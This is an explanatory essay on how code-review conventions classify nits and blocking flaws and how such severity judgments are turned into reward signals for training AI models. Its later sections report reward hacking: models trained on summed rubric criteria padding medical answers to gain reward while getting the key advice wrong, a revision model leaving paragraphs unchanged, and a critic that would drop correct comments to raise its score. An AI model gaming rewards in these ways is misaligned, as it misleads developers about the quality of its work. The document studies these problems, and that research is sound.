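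Conventional Comments is a public standard in which each review comment starts with a label. A "nitpick" is a trivial request based on preference and is "non-blocking by nature". An "issue" is a specific problem, which the reviewer can mark "(blocking)" or "(non-blocking)". The reviewer can also add "(if-minor)" to a comment, which means the author should deal with it only if the work turns out to be small.

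The web company Netlify found "nit" too vague, because some nits concerned its code standards and some comments without the label weren't urgent. In *Feedback Ladders* (2020), swyx describes the five levels Netlify's team uses instead, named after obstacles in a half-built house.

| Level | Does it block the change? | What the team does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain | Yes, and all related work too | Acts immediately |
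| Boulder | Yes | Fixes it before approval |
| Pebble | No | Fixes it later |
| Sand | No | Considers it later, and acts if another team member agrees |
| Dust | No | Takes it or leaves it |

A Mozilla developer wrote in *Review Feedback* (2020) that their team rarely or never rejects code outright. The team discusses larger plans as design proposals first, so it can reject a bad idea before anyone writes the code.

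Gerrit, a review tool that Android's developers use, relies on votes. Gerrit's *Review Labels* defines five.

| Vote | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Approved | The change needs at least one |
| +1 | Looks good, but someone else must approve | None |
| 0 | No opinion | None |
| −1 | The reviewer would prefer another version but can live with this one | None |
| −2 | This must not go in | Blocks the change |

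The default rule is:

Merge if highest vote = +2 and lowest vote > −2

The votes are not added together. Two votes of +1 don't count as a +2, ten votes of −1 can't block a change that has a +2, and a single −2 blocks a change even if everyone else approves it.

### The two jobs of a nit label

A reviewer who writes "nit" usually means that the flaw is small and that the author can merge the change without fixing it. Google's documents differ on the second point. Its guide to comments describes a nit as something the author technically should do. Under its review standard, summarised in *The Standard of Code Review* (2019), reviewers use the prefix when the author doesn't have to resolve the comment in this change. Anthropic's definition for its AI reviewer combines the two: "A minor issue, worth fixing but not blocking".

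Severity and blocking can come apart, and Conventional Comments has a label for each combination.

| | The author must fix it first | The author may merge without fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Small flaw | todo | nitpick |
| Larger problem | issue (blocking) | issue (non-blocking) |

A "todo" is a trivial but necessary change, and the standard treats "typo" much like a todo. The misspelled word in answer D could therefore hold up the change if the reviewer labels it "typo" but not if they label it "nitpick", although it is equally trivial either way.

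If the nits don't block, the decision depends only on the other comments:

Approve if the number of unresolved blocking comments = 0

The number of nits doesn't appear in this rule, so each nit has a weight of zero. Even a small weight could add up. If each nit counted for 1 point and a team rejected changes with more than 5 points, D's six nits would hold it up even after its author had fixed the security hole. Under the conventions above, no number of nits can hold up a change, so a reviewer who thinks the code is too messy to accept has to write a blocking comment about the mess as a whole, or withhold approval without one.

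Non-blocking comments have no weight in the approval decision, but they can still create work. The code's author may spend an hour on the nits, and a comment that Netlify calls a "pebble" creates work for later.

### One security hole and six nits

Suppose the programmer submits answer D as a proposed change. The reviewer posts one comment about the missing check on file names and six nits, including ones on the variable `tmp2`, the unused import and the misspelled word. The last row of the table refers to an automatic check on GitHub and assumes the tool has found all seven flaws.

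| Convention | Comment on the security hole | The six nits | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unresolved, and no LGTM | "Nit", posted as resolved | The repair, an LGTM and approval |
| Conventional Comments | issue (blocking) | nitpick | The repair |
| Netlify | Boulder | Sand or dust | The repair |
| Gerrit | A vote of −2 | Comments without a vote | A withdrawn −2 and someone's +2 |
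| GitHub, blocking at "Warning and above" | Error | Note | A repaired or dismissed Error |

Answer D gets the same decision in every row as answer C, which is missing the same check but has no nits. Once the author adds the check, D can be merged with all six of its nits. Answer A could be merged with its eight. The decision on answer B depends on whether the reviewer treats its one major flaw as blocking.

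In Google's tool, a comment labeled "Nit:" still counts as unresolved if the reviewer leaves it at the default status. The author then has six comments to clear by clicking "Done" or "Ack" (acknowledged) on each, which takes a little effort but doesn't require changing the code.

Google's reviewers can also give an LGTM while comments are still unresolved, and the tool doesn't make them check the repairs. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* recommends this especially when the author and reviewer work in different time zones and the author would otherwise lose a day. *Writing review comments*, a guide for the Tidyverse team, which develops software in R, describes "approved with comments" as the team's most common kind of review. It suits cases where the reviewer trusts the author to deal with the comments, or where the remaining changes are minor and optional. D's nits are minor and optional,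 but its security hole could be approved only on trust, and nobody would then check that the repair works.

In Gerrit, a reviewer who finds a security hole can block the change by voting −2. The block stays in force after the author uploads a corrected version, until the reviewer changes the vote. A −1 doesn't block approval, whether it is for a security hole or untidy quotation marks, so a colleague who hasn't noticed the hole can still approve the change with a +2.

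### Merge gates that use severity labels

Some tools apply the blocking rule automatically. GitHub's *Preventing code quality issues from reaching your default branch* explains that its scanner labels each finding Error, Warning or Note, and that administrators can choose the lowest level that blocks a merge. At "Warning and above", the author must deal with every Error and Warning, while Notes have no effect. At the strictest setting, every finding blocks, so one Note about quotation marks stops D just as firmly as the security hole does. Depending on the threshold, a nit therefore either has no weight or blocks the merge. GitHub has a similar gate for security alerts.

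Qodex, an AI reviewer, can block merges if a team turns that option on. By default, only critical findings block a merge, but the team can lower the threshold to major, minor or nitpick.

The label on GitHub reflects the expected impact of breaking a rule in typical code, but a particular case may be harmless. Developers can therefore dismiss a finding if they give a reason, such as that the code is only used in tests. The gate then opens, although the finding stays in a list of outstanding problems. An open gate therefore means that someone has either fixed or dismissed each serious finding.

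### The case against the word "nit"

Michael Kropat argues in *Banish the word “nitpick” from code reviews* that teams should stop using the word. He objects that "nit" covers both valuable but optional suggestions and remarks that nobody needed to make, and that reviewers who get used to the label use it to excuse posting any passing thought. He proposes that reviewers comment only on details that the team agrees are important, which excludes nits because they are unimportant by definition.

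Kropat accepts comments about readability, such as suggesting a better name for a variable, but would leave line lengths and brace placement to software that enforces a consistent style. Like Google, he wants authors to know which comments they have to address and which are optional. He offers seven categories for teams to choose from, including "must address in the current PR" (pull request), work for a later date, praise and questions. They disagree about whether having a convenient word for unimportant comments encourages reviewers to write more of them. A team could test this by counting its comments before and after banning the word, but Kropat argues from experience, and neither Google nor Conventional Comments gives measurements to support the benefits it claims for labels.

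He also describes how the same suggestion can be welcome or infuriating, depending on when it arrives. Two people programming together can rename a parameter in a moment. If the suggestion arrives a week later, the author may lose an hour to switching tasks, making the change and waiting for the tests. How much a nit disrupts the author's work therefore depends partly on how quickly the team reviews code, and a severity label doesn't record that.

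In *On Code Reviews*, a developer finds that a full set of labels makes comments less warm, but still marks nits and, when it helps, blocking comments.

Another proposal is for reviewers to block a change over a comment only if addressing it would improve the code by at least half a letter grade. Otherwise, they leave the comment as a suggestion. The decision depends on the size of the improvement, not on whether the reviewer called the comment a nit. A poor variable name could block a change if it made the code much harder to read, but a matter of personal style could not. However, reviewers apply the test to one comment at a time. Fixing all six of D's nits might improve the code by half a grade, but if no single fix did, none of them would block the change.

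### Which comments developers value

According to *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018), an earlier study found that 34.5% of review comments in five large Microsoft projects weren't useful. Developers there valued comments that led to a change within about ten lines, and later researchers defined usefulness this way. By that definition, a nit about quotation marks is useful if the author fixes it, but a correct warning about a security hole that the author ignores is not.

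*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) describes a survey in which Turzo and Bosu asked software practitioners to rank types of review comment. The practitioners ranked functional defects, validation, logic, interfaces and the choice of solution highest, and documentation, code organisation and visual layout lower. The paper also cites a finding that about 75% of review comments concern maintainability and only 25% concern how the program functions. Reviewers may therefore spend much of their effort on comments that developers value less. Comments about maintainability can still be important, though, because a confusing structure can cause years of trouble.

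There is less evidence on whether nits delay changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study that classed 44.47% of comments as not useful, and asserts that such comments lengthen the time to merge, but gives no figure for the delay. In *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analysed half a million reviews and estimated that shortening the wait after acceptance could speed up reviews in one tool, Phabricator, by 29% to 63%. When a reviewer approves a change with comments, the author fixes the nits during this wait. But approved changes also wait for somebody to merge them, and Kudrjavets and colleagues suggest merging them automatically. Neither paper separates nits from other causes of delay, or shows how often nits prevent a change from being merged at all.

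D, with seven comments, would be unusual in any event. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports an average of two or three comments per request in open-source projects.

### How often developers act on AI comments

AI reviewers make it possible to study far more comments, but researchers disagree about what counts as acting on one. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) looked for changes to the code after comments from several automated tools. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) checked whether a reviewer's replacement code ended up in the merged program, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted how often people marked comments as resolved, using 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers. *Is Agentic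 Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified developers' responses to reviews by the AI tool CodeRabbit. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 180,739 suggestions from the company's own AI reviewer.

| Source | What counts as acting on a comment | AI reviewers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | A valid comment leads to a code change | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
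| Zhong and colleagues | The merged program adopts the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the comment resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% | – |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | The developer doesn't reject the comment | 40.6% to 45.8% for common types of comment | – |
| Kodus | The suggestion becomes code | 33% | – |

The high rates in the third row come from the weakest test. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion doesn't prove the flaw was fixed. An unresolved status can also be misleading. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved.

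Developers dismissed the comment as worthless in only 11 of those discussions. This is weak evidence that nits are a minor nuisance, because people had replied to just 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, and developers are probably more likely to ignore a nit than to argue about it. Developers complain about nits more often when asked directly. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 42% reported AI comments that weren't worth leaving, such as nitpicks, and 39% said there were too many AI comments. More of them, 54%, reported that the AI had missed important issues.

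### Serious findings don't get fixed more often

Kodus found that developers fixed the findings it labeled critical least often, whereas they should fix serious problems more often than trivial ones if they use severity to set their priorities. The result needs confirmation because Kodus sells the reviewer and assigned the labels, but the other evidence doesn't show developers acting on serious comments more often either.

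Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted AI suggestions about defects (16.7%) and code improvements (16.8%) at almost identical rates. Unexpectedly, they adopted people's suggestions slightly less often for defects (53.7%) than for improvements (59.2%). *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (2025) found that developers resolved AI comments about readability, bugs and maintainability more often than comments about design. However, both studies compare comments by type, not severity, and a defect can be less severe than a design flaw.

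Effort could explain much of this. An author can rename a variable with one click, but may need days to correct a bad design. Cynthia and colleagues found that a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor of whether a comment got resolved. Serious findings may also be wrong more often. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, developers rejected comments about functional problems at about the same rate as comments about documentation or code organisation. But they more often rejected the functional comments as invalid, and often rejected the others because they preferred the code as it was.

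The share of comments that developers act on at each level of severity is a poor measure of how much they care about that level. An author may fix five nits because they are easy and leave a security problem open while the team discusses it. The blocking rule would still stop the change until someone resolved the security problem.

### How AI reviewers rank and suppress nits

By default, Anthropic instructs its Code Review service to look for bugs that would break a program in use and to leave out formatting preferences and missing tests. With D, it would probably report the security hole and few of the nits. A team can change these defaults in a file called `REVIEW.md`, which Anthropic says defines what counts as Important or as a Nit and what to skip. The file can also limit the number of nits per review, according to Qlist's *Claude Code · Lesson 22*.

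The service's own check never blocks a merge, but it publishes machine-readable counts of the findings at each level. A team could use these counts to build a gate that blocks changes with any Important findings and ignores nits, or one that blocks changes with more than five nits. The second gate would give nits some weight, even though Anthropic defines a nit as "not blocking".

Zhong and colleagues found that 20% of sampled comments from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported defects, compared with 40% for AI reviewers overall. This seems to conflict with the focus on bugs, but the comments are weak evidence about the Code Review service's current settings because they date from November 2025 or earlier and may not come from that service.

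Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, seems to concentrate on defects. In data from Cynthia and colleagues, 88.6% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, against 18.1% for GitHub's Copilot. Developers' choices about which comments to resolve could explain part of that difference, but not all of it. Of the 2,267 comments Codex wrote, 1,100 were resolved comments about functional defects, so at least 48.5% of all its comments concerned such defects, compared with at most 40.4% for Copilot. This fits the argument by Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI that even a correct comment can take more attention than it is worth. It isn't clear from the counts whether Codex fails to detect minor flaws or detects them and leaves them out.

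An AI reviewer may also miss minor flaws even when it isn't told to suppress them. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested AI models on real code reviews. On average, the models found more than half of the major and critical defects, but a smaller share of the minor and trivial ones. The researchers suggest that minor flaws often depend on subtle local conventions.

GitHub (2026) announced in May that Copilot would label each comment High, Medium or Low and group similar comments. Grouping could stop one bad variable name on ten lines from looking like ten flaws. CodeRabbit's headings, such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" and "Nitpick", describe kinds of comment, so *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) does not treat them as a severity scale.

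Suppressing nits can change a score, though it makes little difference to a yes-or-no decision that ignores them. Suppose a team limits the reviewer to three nits, then gives the critiques to a rater who subtracts 1 point for each nit and 5 for each major flaw. Answer A's eight nits become three, so its penalty falls from 8 points to 3. Answer B's penalty stays at 5 because of its major flaw. The limit puts A ahead of B, although neither the code nor the severity ratio has changed.

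## From judgments to the reward signal

When developers train an AI model on raters' judgments, they use only numbers, not the raters' critiques. They usually train a reward model on raters' choices, or have an AI judge check each answer against written criteria that carry points. They then adjust the AI model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. The reward may weight minor and critical flaws quite differently than the raters did.

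### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual method for turning choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a single number, the reward r, and assumes that the chance of one answer being preferred depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function, so the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the choice. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible, which is the sum over all recorded choices of

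log(1 + e^−(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer))

Each record shows which answer the rater preferred, but not why. If the two answers in a pair start with equal rewards, training pushes those rewards apart equally strongly whether the rater's choice was decided by a security hole or by six minor flaws.

The model can recover some information about severity from how consistently raters choose. If raters reject answers with security holes nearly every time, but reject answers with nits only slightly more than half the time, the fitted reward gap will be much larger for security holes. But consistency also depends on how easy a flaw is to notice. If, hypothetically, 95% of raters preferred a correctly spelled answer to an otherwise identical one with a typo, the fitted gap would be ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 2.9. In the chatbot comparisons that Li and colleagues studied,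 people chose the answer with fewer severe errors only 62.9% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.53. An obvious typo could therefore lower an answer's reward more than a severe error that many raters miss.

### Raters who follow different rules

Suppose 60% of raters apply a lexicographic rule, which puts A ahead because it has no major flaw. The other 40% add up points with weights of 1 and 5 and prefer B. The fitted gap is

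r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This gap amounts to a weak preference for A that no rater holds. Every rater in the example is certain, but they disagree about the rule for weighing flaws. The same gap would result if all the raters found A and B almost equally good and chose A slightly more often.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that raters disagree because of personal biases, which vary smoothly according to a logistic distribution. Two groups of raters with firm and opposite rules don't fit this assumption.

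Later training can turn the weak preference into a strong one. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If A and B were equally likely at first, A becomes 1.5 times as likely as B when β is 1, and 58 times as likely when β is 10. The model would then almost always write answers like A, although 40% of raters prefer B.

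Many developers also replace the individual choices with a majority vote before they fit the rewards. The 60% then becomes 100%, and the raters who add up points have no influence on that pair. No finite gap between the rewards fits a 100% preference perfectly, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

With more than two answers, the fitted rewards can reverse the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rule a rater applied. They prove that, with hidden context, the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. Suppose 60% of raters are lexicographic as before, and the other 40% are in a hurry and prefer the answer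 with fewer comments. The table shows how often each answer wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 80% | 100% | 73% |
| C | 40% | 20% | – | 100% | 53% |
| D | 40% | 0% | 0% | – | 13% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards imply that B beats A 62% of the time. B does well because the lexicographic raters put it second, while the hurried raters put A last. Without C and D in the data, A would get the higher reward. The ranking of A and B therefore depends partly on which bad answers the developer included.

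The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each answer, whereas real reward models have to generalise from a few comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied what happens in practice, using two sets of preference data in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, with more than a slight preference on at least one side, in 39% of pairs in one set and 24% in the other.

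Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on combined scores from 1 to 5. Its rewards for two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters had agreed on the winner and by 1.22 when they had disagreed, so the gap was only about a fifth smaller. The gap was 0.86 even for pairs that most raters called a tie, partly because the measure ignores which answer scored higher, so random errors also produce a gap. Training on every rater's judgment instead of the combined ones didn't solve the problem.

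These results show that reward models hide disagreement, but not that raters disagreed because they used different rules for combining flaws. The researchers found that answer length played a part in about 40% of disagreements, and errors in only 14% to 24%. When raters disagree about an error, some may also have missed it rather than weighed it differently.

Zhang's and Siththaranjan's teams both propose reward models that predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan's team tested the idea on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Their model detected the conflict without information about which instruction each rater had followed. A developer who changes the severity instructions halfway through a project would create the same kind of mixed data.

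### When C and D join the group

Developers often don't use the rewards as they stand. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same request. The method then standardises their rewards:

Training signal = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

A positive signal makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the group contains only A and B, with penalties of 8 and 5, their rewards are −8 and −5. The average is −6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so A's signal is −1 and B's is +1. With any two unequal rewards, the lower one gives −1 and the higher one gives +1, so A would still get −1 if it had only six nits.

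Adding C and D to the group changes the signals for A and B, and the change depends on the penalty for a critical flaw.

| Group | A | B | C | D | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | −1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | 2.00 |
| All four, critical flaw = 10 | 0.43 | 1.18 | −0.06 | −1.55 | 0.75 |
| All four, critical flaw = 25 | 0.84 | 1.11 | −0.70 | −1.25 | 0.27 |
| All four, critical flaw = 100 | 0.97 | 1.03 | −0.94 | −1.06 | 0.06 |

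With MQM's default penalty of 25, the gap between A and B falls from 2 to 0.27, and A's signal becomes positive. Training now encourages the untidy answer because the other two are so much worse. The nits still add 8 penalty points, but they hardly affect what the model learns from this group. A larger penalty for critical flaws weakens their effect further.

This may be a sensible order, since a model that often writes security holes should learn to avoid those first. Once they become rare, most groups will contain only answers like A and B, and nits will strongly affect the signal again. This prediction follows from the formula, but confirming it would require a training experiment.

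Standardising can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this problem in AI agents that received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When little else varied within a group, standardising scaled this reward up to full size. Changing its weight tenfold made no systematic difference to the signal, and training collapsed at every setting. By the same arithmetic, a group of four correct programs that differ only in quotation marks would produce signals as large as those from a group that includes a program with a security hole.

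Some methods skip the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO both subtract the average, but only GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without the division, the gap between A and B stays at 3 whether or not C and D are present. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry style model. Dropping it made little difference in mathematics, where answers were scored only as right or wrong.

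### Standardising each kind of flaw separately

A total also doesn't show which flaws produced it. Under weights of 1 and 5, a program with five nits and one with a single major flaw both get −5, so they receive the same signal. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of AI-written image captions, proves that this happens whenever a method adds up rewards before standardising them. *Decomposer* (2026), which concerns a model that turns music into code, adds that the component that varies most can dominate the total, regardless of the intended weights. In the group of A to D, critical flaws are that component.

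In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose standardising each reward separately and then adding the results. Their method outperformed GRPO on tasks such as mathematics and tool use. The rewards covered qualities such as correctness, format and length, rather than levels of severity.

If minor, major and critical flaws each form a separate reward, standardising the three rewards separately and weighting them equally gives A 0.32, B 0.25, C 0.56 and D −1.12. C comes first despite its security hole because it has no minor or major flaws and standardising has removed the difference between penalties of 1, 5 and 25.

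Developers can reapply those weights after standardising, which puts C far behind A and B. But one major flaw then lowers the signal as much as about 41 minor ones, instead of 5, because minor flaws vary a lot in this group and major ones hardly vary. A therefore scores higher than B. The same weights would produce a different severity ratio in another group of answers.

### Translation rewards based on severity

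Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, trained translation models on severity labels. An AI system called xCOMET marked the errors in each translation as minor, major or critical. Each word's reward depended on its label, so the model got feedback on the words that were wrong instead of one score for the sentence.

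The researchers first had to decide how many points each label was worth. They compared five sets of values on English-to-French translation. The last column shows the result on COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Reward per word | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training on example translations) | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
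| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights, positive and reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| The researchers' own values | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Their own values, negative and reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The MQM weights brought no improvement over ordinary training, while the researchers' own values raised the score by more than a point. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradual steps between levels, and suggest that abrupt changes in reward make learning unstable. But gradual steps can't be the whole explanation, because the values in the last row also double from one level to the next and did no better than the MQM weights.

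The best values also penalize minor errors much more heavily than MQM does. A word with a minor error earns 4 points less than a correct one, a word with a major error 6 less and a word with a critical error 7 less, so the ratio of major to minor penalties is 1.5. If each flaw in A and B affected one word, A would lose 32 points and B only 6. Weights that describe how much errors matter to readers may therefore work poorly for teaching a model to avoid those errors.

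The comparison covers one model and one language pair. Another automatic measure, based on matching sequences of letters, fell by about 7 points with every set of values. Professional translators later rated some of the trained models, but they didn't compare the different values. On a set of shorter texts, they gave similar ratings to models trained with word-level rewards and models trained with single-score rewards. On a set that included longer texts, they rated the models trained with word-level rewards 2.3 points higher out of 100.

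### Rubrics that carry points

Outside translation, developers increasingly calculate rewards from a rubric, a list of written criteria for one particular request. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. HealthBench, a benchmark with 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, made the approach widely known. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives its scoring rule:

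Score = points for the criteria that apply to the answer ÷ all the positive points available

Some criteria describe harmful behaviour and carry negative points. The rule is a weighted sum, and therefore compensatory.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such scores for training. An AI model wrote the rubrics using reference answers and labelled each criterion Essential (1.0 points), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9). *Rubricon* (2026), a later system for writing rubrics, gives 5 points for a Critical criterion, 3 for a Major one and 1 for a Minor one.

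These scales are much flatter than MQM's. Suppose a rubric for the file-reading function had one criterion for each flaw in the four critiques: eight about tidiness, one about the empty list and one about the security check. The table shows the share of points each answer would earn.

| Minor / major / critical | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards*: 0.3 / 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
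| *Rubricon*: 1 / 3 / 5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| MQM default: 1 / 5 / 25 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

With either set of rubric weights, C scores far higher than A, even though C exposes users' files and A works correctly. Few real rubrics would include eight criteria about tidiness. Gunjal's medical rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, and only 22% were Optional. But the example shows how much the ranking depends on how many minor criteria the rubric includes.

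Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric, including the labels, and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10. Models trained on these overall scores did best, and on HealthBench they beat models trained with a judge that had no rubric by up to 31%. The researchers consider fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to set well.

In another test, they removed parts of the rubrics and measured the trained model's HealthBench score. The model scored 37.2% with complete rubrics, 34.9% with only the Essential criteria, and 38.8% with all the criteria but no importance labels. The less important criteria therefore seemed to help the model learn, while the importance labels did not. But the differences are small, and an AI model wrote both the criteria and the labels.

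### Higher scores, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether a weighted sum lets a model make up for missing what matters most. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with rubrics. An AI judge then scored its answers in two ways. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right.

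| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same sum, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| The same criteria in groups, with points only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| The judge's overall score after reading all the criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

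Training on the sum raised coverage, halved appropriateness, and made the model's answers four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

To explain this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to imitate the trained models' habits and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning one more relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model can therefore get a higher reward by adding easy remarks than by learning to make a difficult decision.

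Giving the critical criteria three times the weight didn't help. Liu's team reports a similar problem with other rewards, where a model may keep optimizing for an easy goal even if a much harder one carries more weight. If a group of criteria instead earns points only when the answer meets all of them, an easy remark adds little to the expected reward unless the model is also likely to meet the rest.

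This is good evidence against relying on a higher severity ratio, but weaker evidence for a strict veto. Groups that gave partial credit did about as well as groups that gave all-or-nothing credit, and so did the judge's overall score. None of the methods in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Points still add up across groups, so longer answers kept earning more. The results also varied by subject, and in creative and practical writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points with the ordinary sum.

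### Critical criteria as gates

Other researchers let a critical criterion cancel the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by a check on every criterion that forbids a known way of cheating:

Reward = ordinary reward × (1 if the answer violates no forbidden criterion, otherwise 0)

With Gunjal's weights and the security check as a gate, A would receive a reward of 0.41 and B 0.83, while C and D would receive 0. If the author also made the empty-list criterion a gate, only A would receive a reward above 0.

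Designers use several versions of this rule. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images accurately, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the other criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, applies a penalty score to only one dimension of the rubric. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, cancel the reward if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but not if it only partly meets one.

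Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with their rewards than with rewards for the final answer alone. But they also introduced detailed criteria and new ways of checking them, so the gate's share of the improvement is unknown.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) used the same rubric judgments either as gates, which rejected whole groups of answers from training, or as points added to the main reward, and kept everything else unchanged. Models trained with the gates did better at both revising paragraphs and answering medical questions. With the points, the model trained to revise paragraphs learned to leave them unchanged.

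Gates also affect the result of standardising, because giving C and D both 0 widens the spread of rewards less than penalties of 25 and 31 do. After standardising, the gated rewards of A and B are 1.2 apart, so tidiness influences training much more than it did when the gap was 0.27.

When every answer in a group fails a gate, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a related problem when it merged all of a rubric's criteria into one pass-or-fail judgment. About two-thirds of the groups then had identical rewards, and coverage was lower than with several separate judgments.

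### Approvals and polish

A developer could use code review decisions as a reward, with 1 for an approved change and 0 for a rejected one. Under the common convention that nits never block approval, A would earn 1 with or without its eight nits. When all the answers in a group earn approval, their standardised signals are all zero, so training would not push the model towards tidier code.

This effect is inferred from the approval rule and the reward formula, not measured. It also depends on which training data the developer uses. Authors often fix nits before merging a change, even though they don't have to. A model could learn those repairs by imitating the merged code, but not from approvals alone.

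Ignoring polish may be reasonable when programmers disagree about what counts as polished. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experts to compare 2,944 pairs of working Python programs that differed in comments, structure, readability or efficiency. The experts used all of a six-point scale from strongly preferring one version to strongly preferring the other, while most AI models chose the two extremes. A developer who adds an AI judge to reward polish might therefore train the model on stronger preferences than programmers have.

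### Critics that leave out small flaws

A similar problem can arise when developers train the critic. McAleese and colleagues told contractors to favour critiques without nitpicks and trained CriticGPT's reward model on their ratings. If raters always lower a critique's rating for commenting on a small flaw, the critic gets a higher reward by leaving the comment out, even when the comment is correct.

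The critic may also stop mentioning flaws when their severity is uncertain. Suppose raters add 1 point for a comment they consider serious and subtract 0.5 for one they consider a nitpick. On average, a comment then raises the critic's score only if the chance that raters will consider it serious is above one in three. A critic that is 25% sure a missing check matters would do better not to mention it.

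The critic's silence about small flaws could then affect the model that writes the answers. If the critic reports only D's security hole, the rater receives the same critique for C and D and has no reason to prefer C. The critique of A would be empty. Training would no longer discourage small flaws, even though nobody had decided that they were acceptable.

This chain is also an inference. The contractors' form recorded whether a critique contained a nitpick, so we can't tell from the ratings how many genuine small flaws CriticGPT learned to omit. The bonus for longer critiques also discouraged such omissions. A developer could measure the effect by planting minor flaws in sound programs and counting how many the critic reports before and after training.
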